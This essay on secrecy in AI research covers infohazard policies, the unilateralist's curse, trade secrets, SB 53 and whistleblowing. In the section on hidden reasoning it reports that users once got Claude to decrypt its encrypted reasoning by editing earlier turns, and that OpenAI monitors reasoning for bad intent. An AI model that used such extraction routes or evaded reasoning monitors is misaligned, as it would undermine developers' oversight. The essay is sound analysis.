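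An employee could tell colleagues that she was working on a secret project, but nothing more. Taylor had wanted MIRI to allow this. If an outsider asked directly, staff were supposed to admit that they were following a policy of hiding things and explain why. Conjecture called this "meta-honesty". But it also advised staff to avoid hinting at secrets where possible and to talk about other work instead, so most outsiders would not know to ask.

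Conjecture seems to have thought about how secrecy affects its staff. Most of them were young immigrants who socialised mainly with one another, and they could no longer talk freely about their work. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* suggested giving people some open projects alongside their secret ones, or letting a trusted friend know roughly what a project was about, though the company promised neither. It also told staff that access to a secret was not a sign of status, an attitude Kantrowitz thought secret organisations lose. Staff may not have believed this. Leahy had access to every secret, and he decided whether a leak was deliberate. Deliberate leaks meant dismissal. If Leahy was the suspect, Alfour would judge the case.

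Readers of the policy worried more about speed. One objected to requiring everyone's consent, and expected outside advisers to take months over decisions that should take days. The same reader suggested that two people should know all the secrets, because a chief executive who alone knew them would have nobody to discuss strategy with. Another pointed out that the more people knew a secret, the harder it would be to release it.

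### What became of the policy

Conjecture planned to review the rules every quarter and, after trying them for some months, to write better guidance on choosing a level. One reader asked for a report after six months. Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), the version on the company's website, keeps the rules almost unchanged but omits the promise of better guidance. It still requires approval from trusted outsiders but names no candidates. Little is publicly known about how often staff used the rules or whether anyone broke them.

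In March 2026 Leahy announced that he was leaving Conjecture and joining ControlAI as its US director, according to the encyclopedia article *Connor Leahy*. ControlAI is a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence. Like MIRI's leaders, he had moved from keeping his organisation's research secret to asking governments to restrict everyone's research. Conjecture's policy does not explain what should happen to its secrets if the company closes, so a former employee might not know whom to ask for permission to discuss them.

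### Rules for a whole field

Conjecture could dismiss an employee who leaked, but it had no such power over researchers elsewhere. Two years earlier, in *Needed*, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy (2020) had asked for guidelines that many organisations could share. She argued that researchers should not each have to work out alone which results to publish and what to do with the rest. Organisations might already have their own rules, but as far as she knew they did not compare them.

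She offered considerations instead of a finished policy. She thought a result that might bring AGI sooner could still be worth publishing if it made a good outcome more likely. She expected researchers to publish most of their work as long as no single group could build a safe AGI alone, but secrecy would become more attractive once one group might be able to. She suggested judging a result's danger by how much it contributes to something still needed to build AGI, and by how practical and surprising it is. Researchers would need a list of what is still needed to use this test, and she recognised that the list might itself be hazardous.

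A commenter proposed a simpler test, which assumes that humanity is in a race between alignment and capabilities and that nobody knows how much of either is enough. Under this test, a researcher should publish a result only if it adds more alignment per unit of capabilities than the rest of the world's research does. Kosoy objected with the example of a careful researcher who usually adds ten units of alignment for every one of capabilities, while the rest of the world adds one for every ten. A result of hers that adds two for every ten would pass the test, but publishing it may still make the overall balance worse, because her own good work has already raised the average. The test also requires her to measure how much a result adds to alignment and to capabilities, which nobody knows how to do.

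Kosoy meant her guidelines to be voluntary. People who pledged to follow them would earn some trust and might hear about unpublished work. Another commenter wanted the wider AI research community to help write the guidelines, since they would determine what that community was allowed to know. Kosoy refused because she believed most of its work was actively harmful, and it was the community she wanted to keep information from. This makes sense for a group guarding its own results, but it gives the people denied the information no say in judging whether its dangers are real.

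Thane Ruthenis, who writes about alignment on LessWrong, later proposed that researchers should not pass on what a colleague tells them if she considers it an exfohazard, even if they think her worry is absurd. Alignment researchers hold very different views of how AI might go wrong. If one of those views is correct, it probably looks unconvincing to nearly everyone else, so researchers who trusted their own views would leak the facts that matter most.

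Taken literally, the rule would let a stranger forbid you to mention birds by telling you that birds are an exfohazard. Ruthenis therefore added an exception that lets you discuss a fact if you already knew it or later discover it yourself. Telling you a secret should then never make you more likely to spread it. A refinement covers facts you would soon have found anyway, which you have to keep secret only for as long as finding them would have taken, such as a week.

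One reader took the rule to mean that he could not discuss Alice's research if Bob, who had nothing to do with it, thought it dangerous. Ruthenis clarified that only the judgement of the person who told you counts. The reader then saw little difference between this and the ordinary rule about keeping a confidence. Ruthenis replied that people accept that a friend's personal secret is hers to reveal, but may think that the danger of an idea is a question of fact, on which they can disagree with her.

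In 2024 another LessWrong user went further and asked people to stop publishing ideas about AI.

### A promise, a harm and another person's judgement

These proposals rest on different duties. An employee who signed Conjecture's non-disclosure agreement promised to keep its secrets. That promise binds her even if she thinks a particular secret is harmless, unless the company releases her from it. People who pledged to follow Kosoy's guidelines would be in the same position, but people who hadn't pledged would have no such duty, and Joliot had made no such promise to Szilard in 1939.

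People can have a duty to prevent harm even if they have promised nothing. Someone who discovers how to make a nuclear weapon from household materials should keep quiet even if nobody has asked her to. But the duty lapses if the harm is very unlikely or if silence would not prevent it. Most people who write about AI have made no promise, so the plea of 2024 has to rely on this duty. Its supporters would therefore have to show that publishing does more harm than good for AI ideas in general, including those that help people make AI safer or regulate it.

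A person with a duty to defer must act on somebody else's judgement even when she believes it is wrong. Ruthenis's rule imposes this duty only on someone who would not otherwise have the information. Its escape clause puts an AI researcher in much the same position as the university chemist who works out a paint manufacturer's method by himself and is free to publish it.

The rule has a serious weakness because the listener may not have agreed to it before hearing the secret. A researcher could stop a critic from publicly refuting a bad theory by telling her about it and calling it dangerous. LessWrong users were in a similar position when they could not explain why Roko's argument failed. It would be fairer to ask the critic to promise silence before telling her anything, as Conjecture asked its staff. She could then refuse, or agree knowing what she was giving up.

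### The unilateralist's curse

The best argument for deferring to others comes from the unilateralist's curse, and it does not assume that they are wiser. Under the curse, the decision about GPT-2 fell to whoever was most willing to publish a copy. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that the curse can arise even if everyone is unbiased and wants only the common good, since each person may still misjudge the effects. One of their examples is Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who realised in 1939 that fission could produce an enormous explosion. He at first resolved to tell nobody, but when war broke out he confided in colleagues, which by the paper's account set off the British bomb project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat.

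Suppose that several researchers have the same result and that publishing it is truly worth −1, so it would do harm. Each researcher's estimate of the value equals −1 plus a random error, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. She publishes if her estimate is above 0, which happens if her error is greater than 1. The probability of this is

$$p = 1-\Phi(1) \approx 0.16,$$

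where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If $N$ researchers decide independently, the probability that at least one of them publishes is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^N.$$

With one researcher, the harmful result comes out 16 per cent of the time. With five, it comes out 58 per cent of the time, and with ten, 82 per cent. The risk rises because the decision depends on the highest estimate, even though the researchers in a larger group are no more reckless and their average estimate is still correct.

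The same problem arises in reverse if any one researcher can prevent publication. Suppose the result is worth +1, a benefit to the world, and each researcher has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it harmful. If one objection is enough to suppress it, five researchers will suppress it 58 per cent of the time, and ten will suppress it 82 per cent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as part of the same curse, and mention the vetoes of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council.

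The table compares three rules for a group of five, using the same assumptions.

| Rule for five researchers | Chance of publishing a result worth −1 | Chance of suppressing a result worth +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Any one can publish | 58% | about 0.01% |
| Any one can veto | about 0.01% | 58% |
| The majority decides | 3% | 3% |

Conjecture's rule for ending secrecy was a veto. Members of a five-person project that produced something as useful as the +1 result would more often than not have kept it from the public, even before any outsider could object. This might be right if publishing a dangerous result is far worse than losing a useful one, as Conjecture believed. But the company also made secrecy the default and wanted to share research with other alignment groups, so it needed a way to release the many projects that turned out to be harmless.

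### How far the numbers apply

These figures assume that the researchers' errors are independent, but researchers who read the same forums and trust the same experts are likely to make the same mistakes. If their errors were identical, ten of them would publish the harmful result 16 per cent of the time, as often as one researcher would. Real groups fall between these extremes, so the curse is probably weaker in a small community than the formula suggests. However, shared errors also make voting a less effective remedy, because a group whose members all overestimate a danger will suppress a useful result whether it decides by vote or by veto.

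The model also leaves out self-interest. A researcher who publishes gets credit, and a company that keeps a method secret may get an advantage over its rivals. These incentives can bias a decision toward publication or secrecy, regardless of how many people are involved.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this situation should become less willing to act alone. They could start by sharing their evidence and reasoning, which is sensible when they know and trust one another. But if they disagree about whether to spread information, sharing it may be what some of them want to prevent.

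A researcher who cannot consult the others can still allow for the curse. Bidders at an auction face a similar problem, since the person who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it, so a careful bidder offers less than her own estimate. A careful researcher would ask whether publishing would still seem right if everyone else had decided against it. In one version of the model, where results are as likely to be good as bad, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of four researchers should publish only if she estimates the result's value at above 1, instead of above 0. This cuts the chance that a result worth −1 is published from about 50 per cent to 9 per cent, while a result worth +1 would still be published 94 per cent of the time. The rule is hard to apply, however, because each researcher has to guess how many others have the result, and real benefits and harms do not come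 in standard units. The forum post *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed* argues that the curse does not affect every kind of agent.

The paper's last suggestion is to let the group decide while everyone keeps her own opinion, to "comply in action, defy in thought". People could follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or imagine the result of one. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the curse, because her errors are as likely to be too cautious as too bold. A vote is better, as the table shows, but somebody must choose the voters. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote among only those able to act leaves out the people who will be affected. It also leaves out anyone who thought the work too dangerous to start. If alignment researchers voted on what to hide from other AI researchers, as Kosoy's approach might lead them to do, they would leave out most of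 the people who disagree with them.

The most serious objection is historical. Bostrom and colleagues admit that it is not at all clear their principle would have done good in the past. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers even though most colleagues with access presumably thought he should not. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures, and that a vote including outsiders might have supported Ellsberg. They also suggest that scholars were once too deferential for other reasons, so the curse pushed them towards a better balance. Scientists now win prizes for being original and first, so the curse may do more harm today. Another forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, emphasizes their admission about history.

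There is also some evidence that conformity harms science. In the mathematical model of a scientific community used in *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018), a tendency to conform usually led to worse results, although the effect depended on how strong the tendency was and on who communicated with whom. Bostrom and colleagues could answer that they want people to conform only in what they do, and only when an act affects everyone. That would limit the harm, but a dissenter who keeps her evidence to herself cannot change anyone's mind. The principle is therefore most convincing for a specific result whose release nobody could undo, and much less so for opinions about how dangerous AI research is in general.

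### Navaie's review committee

Navaie's procedure of July 2026, part of a proposed code for AI safety research, is the most detailed alternative to letting a lone researcher or a lone objector decide. Each restriction would need a committee that includes the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and at least one outside expert. A company could replace the outside expert with its own safety team if the relevant knowledge was proprietary, but it would still need a named outside reviewer if it claimed that a method made catastrophic failures less likely. For claims used to justify releasing an AI system, Navaie would require a standing body that keeps minutes, like the boards that review medical experiments.

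The committee would choose among publishing everything, removing dangerous details, giving access to approved people, and delaying release. A missing part in its signed statement about the threat would be a reason to refuse the restriction. The public log would list the members' names, the kinds of material withheld, the level of disclosure, and the date or condition for another review. Anyone could challenge the restriction, the choice of members, or secrecy that continued past the review date. A new committee would hear the challenge, and at least half its members would have to be people who took no part in the original decision.

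This would correct several faults in earlier arrangements. Under it, Leahy could not have both kept every secret and had the final say on who might hear it. MIRI's donors would have known that outsiders had examined the reasons for withholding a result. Anyone who thought that a restriction protected a company's reputation would know whom to ask.

The procedure still has problems. The lead researcher has an interest in the decision, and the safety team works for the company. There is also no voting rule. If all three members had to sign before they could withhold a result, then under the earlier assumptions a result worth −1 would get out 40 per cent of the time, because one optimist could refuse to sign. With a majority vote, the figure would be 7 per cent. Some of Conjecture's secrets would not fit the procedure either. A company that wants to hide its interest in a published technique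 would risk revealing that interest if it announced in a public log that it was hiding something about training methods.

The committee is also untested. Navaie tested another part of the code, a scoring system for judging how well papers support their claims, on eight influential alignment papers. A second person scored three of them and largely agreed with him. This shows that two people can use the scoring system similarly, but not that a committee would make good decisions about dangerous information. Navaie plans larger studies and eventually a trial with a journal, funder or laboratory. Until then, he regards the code as an unvalidated proposal.

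A laboratory that adopted the code alone would bear the cost of reviews and outside checks while its competitors did not. Navaie therefore wants conferences, funders and regulators to make parts of the code a condition of publication, money or government contracts. This would pressure researchers who want to publish or need a grant, but a company that pays for its own research and does not care about conference acceptance could still call its methods too dangerous to share without consulting anyone else.

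## GPT-4 and after: safety reasons and trade secrets

OpenAI announced its language model GPT-4 in March 2023 without explaining how it had built the model. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits the model's size, the hardware, the amount of computing power, the make-up of the training data and the training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

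OpenAI withheld most of GPT-4's method but sold access to the model, whereas it had described GPT-2's method and withheld the model. Spammers could therefore try to use GPT-4 on the first day, subject to OpenAI's safeguards. The secrecy mainly hindered people who wanted to build a similar model.

### What OpenAI withheld

The report gives a few basics. GPT-4 is a transformer, the usual design for language models. OpenAI trained it on public and licensed data to predict the next piece of text, then adjusted it using people's feedback on its answers.

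OpenAI also published a result that any rival would want to know. Its engineers trained much smaller models and fitted the curve

$$L(C) = aC^b + c,$$

where $C$ is the computing power used in training, $L$ measures how badly the model predicts text, and $c$ is the error that remains however much computing power one adds. Using models with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, they accurately predicted GPT-4's own error. The chart of this result sets GPT-4's computing power at 1, so readers can see the shape of the curve but not how much computing OpenAI used.

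In Bostrom's terms, OpenAI withheld data, such as GPT-4's exact size, but published an idea, that more computing power predictably gives a better model. This was an odd choice if OpenAI feared that careless rivals would build such models sooner, because the idea probably encouraged them more than the exact size would have. OpenAI did have a safety reason for publishing it, since people can prepare better if they know what a model will be able to do. But the selection also suits a company that wants to impress customers without helping competitors.

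In Vincent's interview for The Verge, *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*, Sutskever said that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" for keeping details of GPT-4 secret. He said that GPT-4 had taken nearly everyone at OpenAI a very long time to make, and that many companies wanted to do the same. He expected safety to matter more as models became able to do a great deal of harm. Of OpenAI's earlier openness he said, "Flat out, we were wrong", although in his 2016 email he had already planned for OpenAI to share less later.

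Vincent also asked about a possible third reason, that the training data might expose OpenAI to copyright claims. Sutskever answered that training data is technology, and that OpenAI hid it for much the same reason as it hid the number of parameters. He did not reply when asked whether OpenAI could rule out that the data included pirated material.

Ben Schmidt, an executive at the AI company Nomic, objected to the secrecy because people need to know what a model was trained on to judge where it will fail. He said he would not trust a self-driving car that had never trained in snow. Sutskever agreed that it would be good for more people to study such models, and said that OpenAI gave some research institutions access. Access lets researchers test a model's answers but does not show them its training data. Fortune (2023) reported that other critics suggested the name "ClosedAI".

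Sutskever expected that within a few years everyone would find it obvious that open-sourcing AI was unwise. Less than two years later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong open-weight model, and Altman said that OpenAI was "on the wrong side of history" about openness (Fortune, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is 'on the wrong side of history'*, 2025). *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate that open-weight models were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. OpenAI's secrecy may have delayed its rivals but did not stop them. Özcan and colleagues add that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, though they warn against taking this as evidence that they are safe.

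### Trade secrets in American law

OpenAI did not need a safety reason to keep GPT-4's design secret, because American law protects trade secrets whether or not they are dangerous. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021) requires the owner to make reasonable efforts to keep the information secret. The information must also have value because other people who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. Before 2016, this second condition referred to what "the public" knew. Under the current wording, a training trick that every AI company knows is not a trade secret, even if nobody else has heard of it.

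Theft, bribery, espionage and persuading an employee to break a promise of secrecy are improper ways to get a trade secret, but taking a product apart or working out the method independently is lawful. According to *Trade Secret—Defined*, a Ninth Circuit model jury instruction, facts that an employee has memorised can also be trade secrets, but her personal skills cannot. An engineer who moves to a rival may use her general knowledge of training models, but not the particular settings she remembers from her old job.

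Bostrom's definition covers trade secrets, but these differ in several ways from hazards to the public. When an AI company cites safety, most people assume it means hazards to the public.

| | Trade secret | Hazard to the public |
|---|---|---|
| Who loses if it gets out | Mainly the owner | People who had no say in the matter |
| Who may waive the secrecy | The owner, for a fee or for nothing | No single person, since nobody can consent for all the possible victims |
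| When the reason for secrecy lapses | When competitors know it or could easily find it, or when the owner stops guarding it | When defences are ready, or when the likely misusers already have it |
| What an independent discoverer may do | Publish | Perhaps nothing, if publishing would cause grave harm |

The same information can be both a trade secret and an information hazard. A cheap way to train a model that breaks into computer networks would be very valuable to its owner and dangerous if misused. Other information is only one of the two, such as the genome of an old virus, which may be dangerous without having commercial value, or a company's customer list, which is usually valuable and harmless.

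### Telling the motives apart

A company that withholds research both for safety and to protect trade secrets can mention only safety without lying, so its statements are weak evidence of its motives, and its behaviour may be better evidence.

A company could show information it withholds from the public to a regulator or an auditor in confidence. The information would remain a trade secret, because the company would still be taking reasonable measures to protect it, and a careful regulator is unlikely to misuse a dangerous method. A company that refuses may therefore have another motive, such as fear of embarrassment or a lawsuit, or it may doubt that the regulator can keep a secret. OpenAI planned to give more details of GPT-4 to third parties who could advise on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. The GPT-4 report did not name them or set a date.

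What a company tells its rivals can help show whether it keeps research secret out of fear for the public or fear of competition. Suppose it finds a way to stop its model from giving advice on poisons. If it mainly wants to protect people, it should want every other company to use the method, but if it mainly wants an advantage, it may prefer to be the only seller of a safe model. A company that licenses a supposedly dangerous method to anyone who pays is also treating it as property. These signs can mislead, because a company may withhold a safety method out of a reasonable fear that a rival would learn from it how to attack the company's model.

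Jess Whittlestone, who had warned in 2019 that laboratories might use the risk of misuse as an excuse, told Vincent that OpenAI had good reasons for secrecy about GPT-4. She still thought individual companies should not make such decisions, and wanted independent third parties to examine the risks of particular models.

### Delayed papers at Google DeepMind

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back papers on generative AI for six months if it considered them strategically sensitive. The company wanted to keep competitors from benefiting, according to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). DeepMind also introduced a tougher internal review, which made it harder to publish work that revealed commercially valuable techniques or exposed weaknesses in its products. The company replied that it remained committed to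 publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to research.

A fixed six-month delay suits a trade secret in a fast-moving industry, because the information soon loses its value, but it would suit a dangerous method only if defences would be ready by then. A company that is reluctant to publish its product's weaknesses would also find it hard to justify this on grounds of public safety, unless it needs time to fix them, because users and other developers who knew about the weaknesses could protect themselves.

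DeepMind may have lost some staff because of the policy. The data company Zeki found that DeepMind's share of research and engineering hires by leading AI companies in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 per cent in 2022–23 to 18.6 per cent in 2025–26. Zeki's researchers think the publication rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to scientists. But the staff who spoke to Nolan also mentioned low morale and rivals' large offers of cash and shares. Of those who left in the past year, 25 per cent went to Anthropic and 14 per cent to OpenAI. Both companies also keep much of their research secret, so a wish to publish can hardly be the whole explanation.

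Secrecy also harms the field as a whole. Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* describes companies keeping private what they might once have published, which slows the exchange of ideas that helped AI grow. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast might see this as a benefit.

### Hidden reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Users can check it for mistakes, but rivals can use it to train a cheaper model that imitates the original, a practice called distillation. When OpenAI launched its o1 models in 2024, it showed users only a summary of the reasoning, citing competitive advantage and user experience. It also wanted to monitor the full text for signs of bad intentions. This works only if the model can express its thoughts freely, and OpenAI did not want users to see the unfiltered text. *Making AI's Thinking More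 Transparent* also finds both safety and commercial motives in the decision, and notes that OpenAI later accused DeepSeek of distilling its models to make R1.

Anthropic gradually became less open about its models' reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned the full text, while the Claude 4 models returned a summary and an encrypted copy, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026). Anthropic said that the summaries keep the benefits of reasoning "while preventing misuse", which could mean misuse by competitors or by criminals. Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking* explains that developers had to request even a summary from Claude Mythos Preview.

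In 2026 Anthropic closed a gap in the encryption. Developers who build on Claude send the encrypted reasoning back with each new message so that the model can continue its work. A user could get Claude to decrypt and print the reasoning by changing the earlier part of the conversation. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a check that the earlier messages, tools and instructions have not changed. If they have, the request fails unless the developer agrees to drop the reasoning. The check first covered accounts opened from 31 August, and then every account using Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Mythos 5.2.

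Anthropic explains that distillers work on an industrial scale with thousands of fake accounts, and that the models they train can gain Claude's abilities without its safeguards against cyberattacks and weapons development. This is a better explanation than "preventing misuse" because it identifies who might take the information and how that could harm the public. But Anthropic would have a reason to stop distillers even if they copied every safeguard, since they would still be selling a cheaper rival. It is therefore impossible to tell from the measure how much each reason counted. The measure also protects the public less if criminals can download an equally capable model, since they would not need a distilled one.

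### The companies' case

Companies have good reason to fear theft, and governments share that fear. Under the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* provisions, a person who steals a trade secret to benefit a foreign government faces up to 15 years in prison, compared with up to 10 years for ordinary commercial theft. In 2024, American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with taking confidential files about the company's AI computing systems while secretly working with companies in China. They later added charges of economic espionage.

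Copying also weakens the incentive to do research, because a rival may cheaply reproduce much of a model that cost a company billions of dollars. Özcan and colleagues want decisions about releasing models to depend on demonstrated safety, but they accept that protecting a competitive advantage can be a legitimate reason to withhold parts of a model. They ask only that companies say precisely which parts they are sharing when they call a model open.

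The most important argument for the companies is that a commercial secret can protect the public too. If a careful company is ahead in the kind of race that Bostrom described in 2017, its trade secrets give it time to pause. But the public benefits only if the company spends some of that time on safety, and outsiders cannot tell whether it does unless it shows them. The argument also covers only information that would help someone catch up, so a company can guard its code against spies and still publish the results of its safety tests.

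### What companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much AI companies tell the public. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power; 30 concern the model and its release; and 36 concern its use and effects. Seven companies prepared their own reports, and the researchers gathered the information for the other six, which included Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI.

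The average score in the index was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and disclosed six things that no other company did. Writer and AI21 Labs, which also sell mainly to businesses, came next. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36, while Mistral, Midjourney and xAI averaged 15. Wan and colleagues suggest that the large American companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one.

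The index's average score had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. The researchers rewrote the indicators for 2025, and companies that prepare their own reports tend to score higher, so the fall since 2024 is weaker evidence of growing secrecy than it looks. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs revealed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, although its total score was among the best. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, according to a summary of the index published by Stanford HAI.

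The index's scores do not reflect whether a disclosure would be dangerous. A company gets one point for publishing its model's weights and another for releasing its training code, so a company that withholds both for good safety reasons loses two points. IBM does not compete to build the most capable models, and can probably disclose things that would be riskier for OpenAI to publish. A perfect score is therefore not a sensible goal for every company.

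But much of what companies withhold could hardly help anyone build a weapon. The indicators include how much water a company used in training, what it pays the people who write training data, and which government contracts involve its model. Companies are most secretive about training data, computing power, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it used to advertise its model, although a model may score well on questions because it has already seen them. Competition or fear of criticism explains this kind of secrecy much better than a hazard to the public does. The case of computing power is less clear, since knowing how much a company used could help a rival estimate how it built its model.

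### What California lets a developer redact

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, recognizes both commercial and safety reasons for secrecy. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) applies mainly to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, and places the most duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part in them.

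A developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The Act does not rank these reasons. The developer must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. A company that follows this rule can no longer just cite safety and competition together for everything it leaves out, as OpenAI did in 2023.

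The rule has weaknesses that Navaie's procedure was meant to avoid. Nobody outside the company has to approve a redaction. The Act sets no date for reviewing it and does not require the developer to send the state the unredacted document. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but would first have to suspect that a redaction was unnecessary.

The Act also does not require developers to publish most of what OpenAI withheld about GPT-4, including the model's size, hardware and training method, so OpenAI would not have had to justify withholding it. A separate California law requires developers to publish documentation about their training data.

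Large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The public cannot obtain these reports under the state's public records law, so officials can receive information that a company might reasonably refuse to publish. For models used internally, however, officials receive only a summary of the risk assessment, without the evidence behind it.

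### Employees who know the secret

A company's employees are best placed to see whether it is hiding a danger or protecting its profits, but most of them have promised to keep quiet. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign even though the shares made up most of his family's wealth.

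Altman said he was embarrassed by the clause and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. Within days the company said it would not do so and released most former employees from their promise not to criticize it. Neither trade secrets nor public safety could have justified that promise, because it forbade even criticism based on public facts. OpenAI still required former employees to keep its confidential information secret.

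In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter on the "right to warn" about advanced AI. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, but many of the dangers of AI involve no crime. They asked companies to let staff criticise them over risks and raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. The signatories accepted that staff should use such a channel first and should not reveal confidential information unnecessarily. If there was no adequate channel, they wanted staff to be free to warn the public.

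Federal trade secret law already gave employees some protection. It allows a person to disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The law firm Troutman explains that Congress wanted to stop employers from bullying whistleblowers with threats of lawsuits. Employers must mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements, or they lose the right to claim extra damages and lawyers' fees from the employee. But the immunity does not clearly cover an employee who believes her company is doing something lawful but very dangerous.

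SB 53 fills part of that gap. It forbids developers to punish a protected employee for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, or to use a contract to stop her from reporting one. The danger must come from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a specified type. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, and can report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and tell her each month what they have done about her report.

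These rules protect only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices a danger while making the training code faster may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers suspected violations. An earlier version of the bill also protected contractors, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The new rules don't protect anyone who goes to a newspaper.

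In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley and several colleagues from both parties introduced a federal bill called the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. As introduced, it covered contractors as well as employees, and it protected reports of serious dangers from AI even when no law had been broken.

### When a promise of silence binds

A confidentiality agreement binds an employee because she promised to keep the information secret, whether or not it is dangerous. Conjecture's staff were bound in the same way. Her employer relied on the promise, and without such promises a company could hardly tell its engineers what they need to know. An engineer who learned GPT-4's size at work should therefore not publish it merely because she thinks the safety argument for hiding it is weak.

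The promise is less binding if the company obtained it unfairly. Someone who reads the terms before taking a job can decline the job, but OpenAI's departing staff learned of the clause when refusing could cost them pay they had already earned. Anyone who signed under that threat had less reason to feel bound. A promise also cannot oblige anyone to help hide a serious wrong, since the people who would be harmed never agreed to the promise.

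The philosopher Richard De George's well-known test permits an employee to go public if her company threatens serious harm to the public, she has told her superior, and she has exhausted internal channels. She has a duty to go public if she also has evidence that would convince an impartial observer and good reason to think that doing so will prevent the harm. The philosopher Michael Davis objected that whistleblowers seldom prevent the harm they report. He based the duty on complicity instead, arguing that someone whose own work contributes to a serious wrong should not help conceal it.

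AI makes De George's test hard to pass. The harm may be years away, experts disagree about how likely it is, and the company may have split the evidence between teams that cannot see each other's work. An employee who waits for proof that would convince everyone may wait too long. But if anyone with a suspicion went to the press, the most alarmed person in a company of thousands would decide what became public, which is an example of the unilateralist's curse. A confidential report to a regulator is a reasonable answer to both problems. If the employee is wrong, an official has wasted some time but the company still has its trade secret, so she can report on much weaker evidence than she would need to justify a public leak.

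A whistleblower can often limit what she reveals. Suppose she knows that her company released a model after it had helped testers plan a poisoning, and that the company left this out of its published risk assessment. She can report that the test took place, what the result was and who decided to omit it, without revealing the questions that produced the plan. The public interest may override her promise to keep the test secret. Her employer could also release her from that promise, but not from her duty to keep the plan from a poisoner, because she owes that duty to the people he might kill.

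## Software flaws and a broken cipher found by AI in 2026

Security researchers who find a flaw in someone else's software usually set a date for publishing it, and often do so on the day they report it. OpenAI, by contrast, set no date for revealing how it had built GPT-4. In 2026 AI systems began to find software flaws by the thousand, faster than people could fix them, and the researchers' deadlines became harder to keep.

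### Coordinated disclosure

Knowledge of a flaw in a widely used program is an information hazard in Bostrom's sense, because someone who has it may be able to attack every computer that runs the program. But the program's maintainers, the people or company responsible for it, cannot fix a flaw they don't know about. In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the maintainers privately, gives them time to release a fix, and then publishes the flaw.

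The usual limit on waiting before publishing a flaw has been 90 days. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows maintainers another 14 days if they are making progress, but sets a target of 7 days in total if attackers are already using the flaw. If the maintainers don't reply, Anthropic takes the report to an outside coordinator and still publishes when the deadline passes. If they release a fix early, Anthropic generally waits some weeks before publishing full technical details, so that users can install the new version.

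People who find software flaws publish them partly because a deadline gives companies a reason to fix flaws they might prefer to ignore. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for serious flaws, said around the start of 2020 that companies had fixed, within its 90-day limit, 97.7 per cent of the flaws it reported, according to Security Magazine. Publication also teaches other researchers what to look for and lets users judge how well a company maintains its products.

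### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

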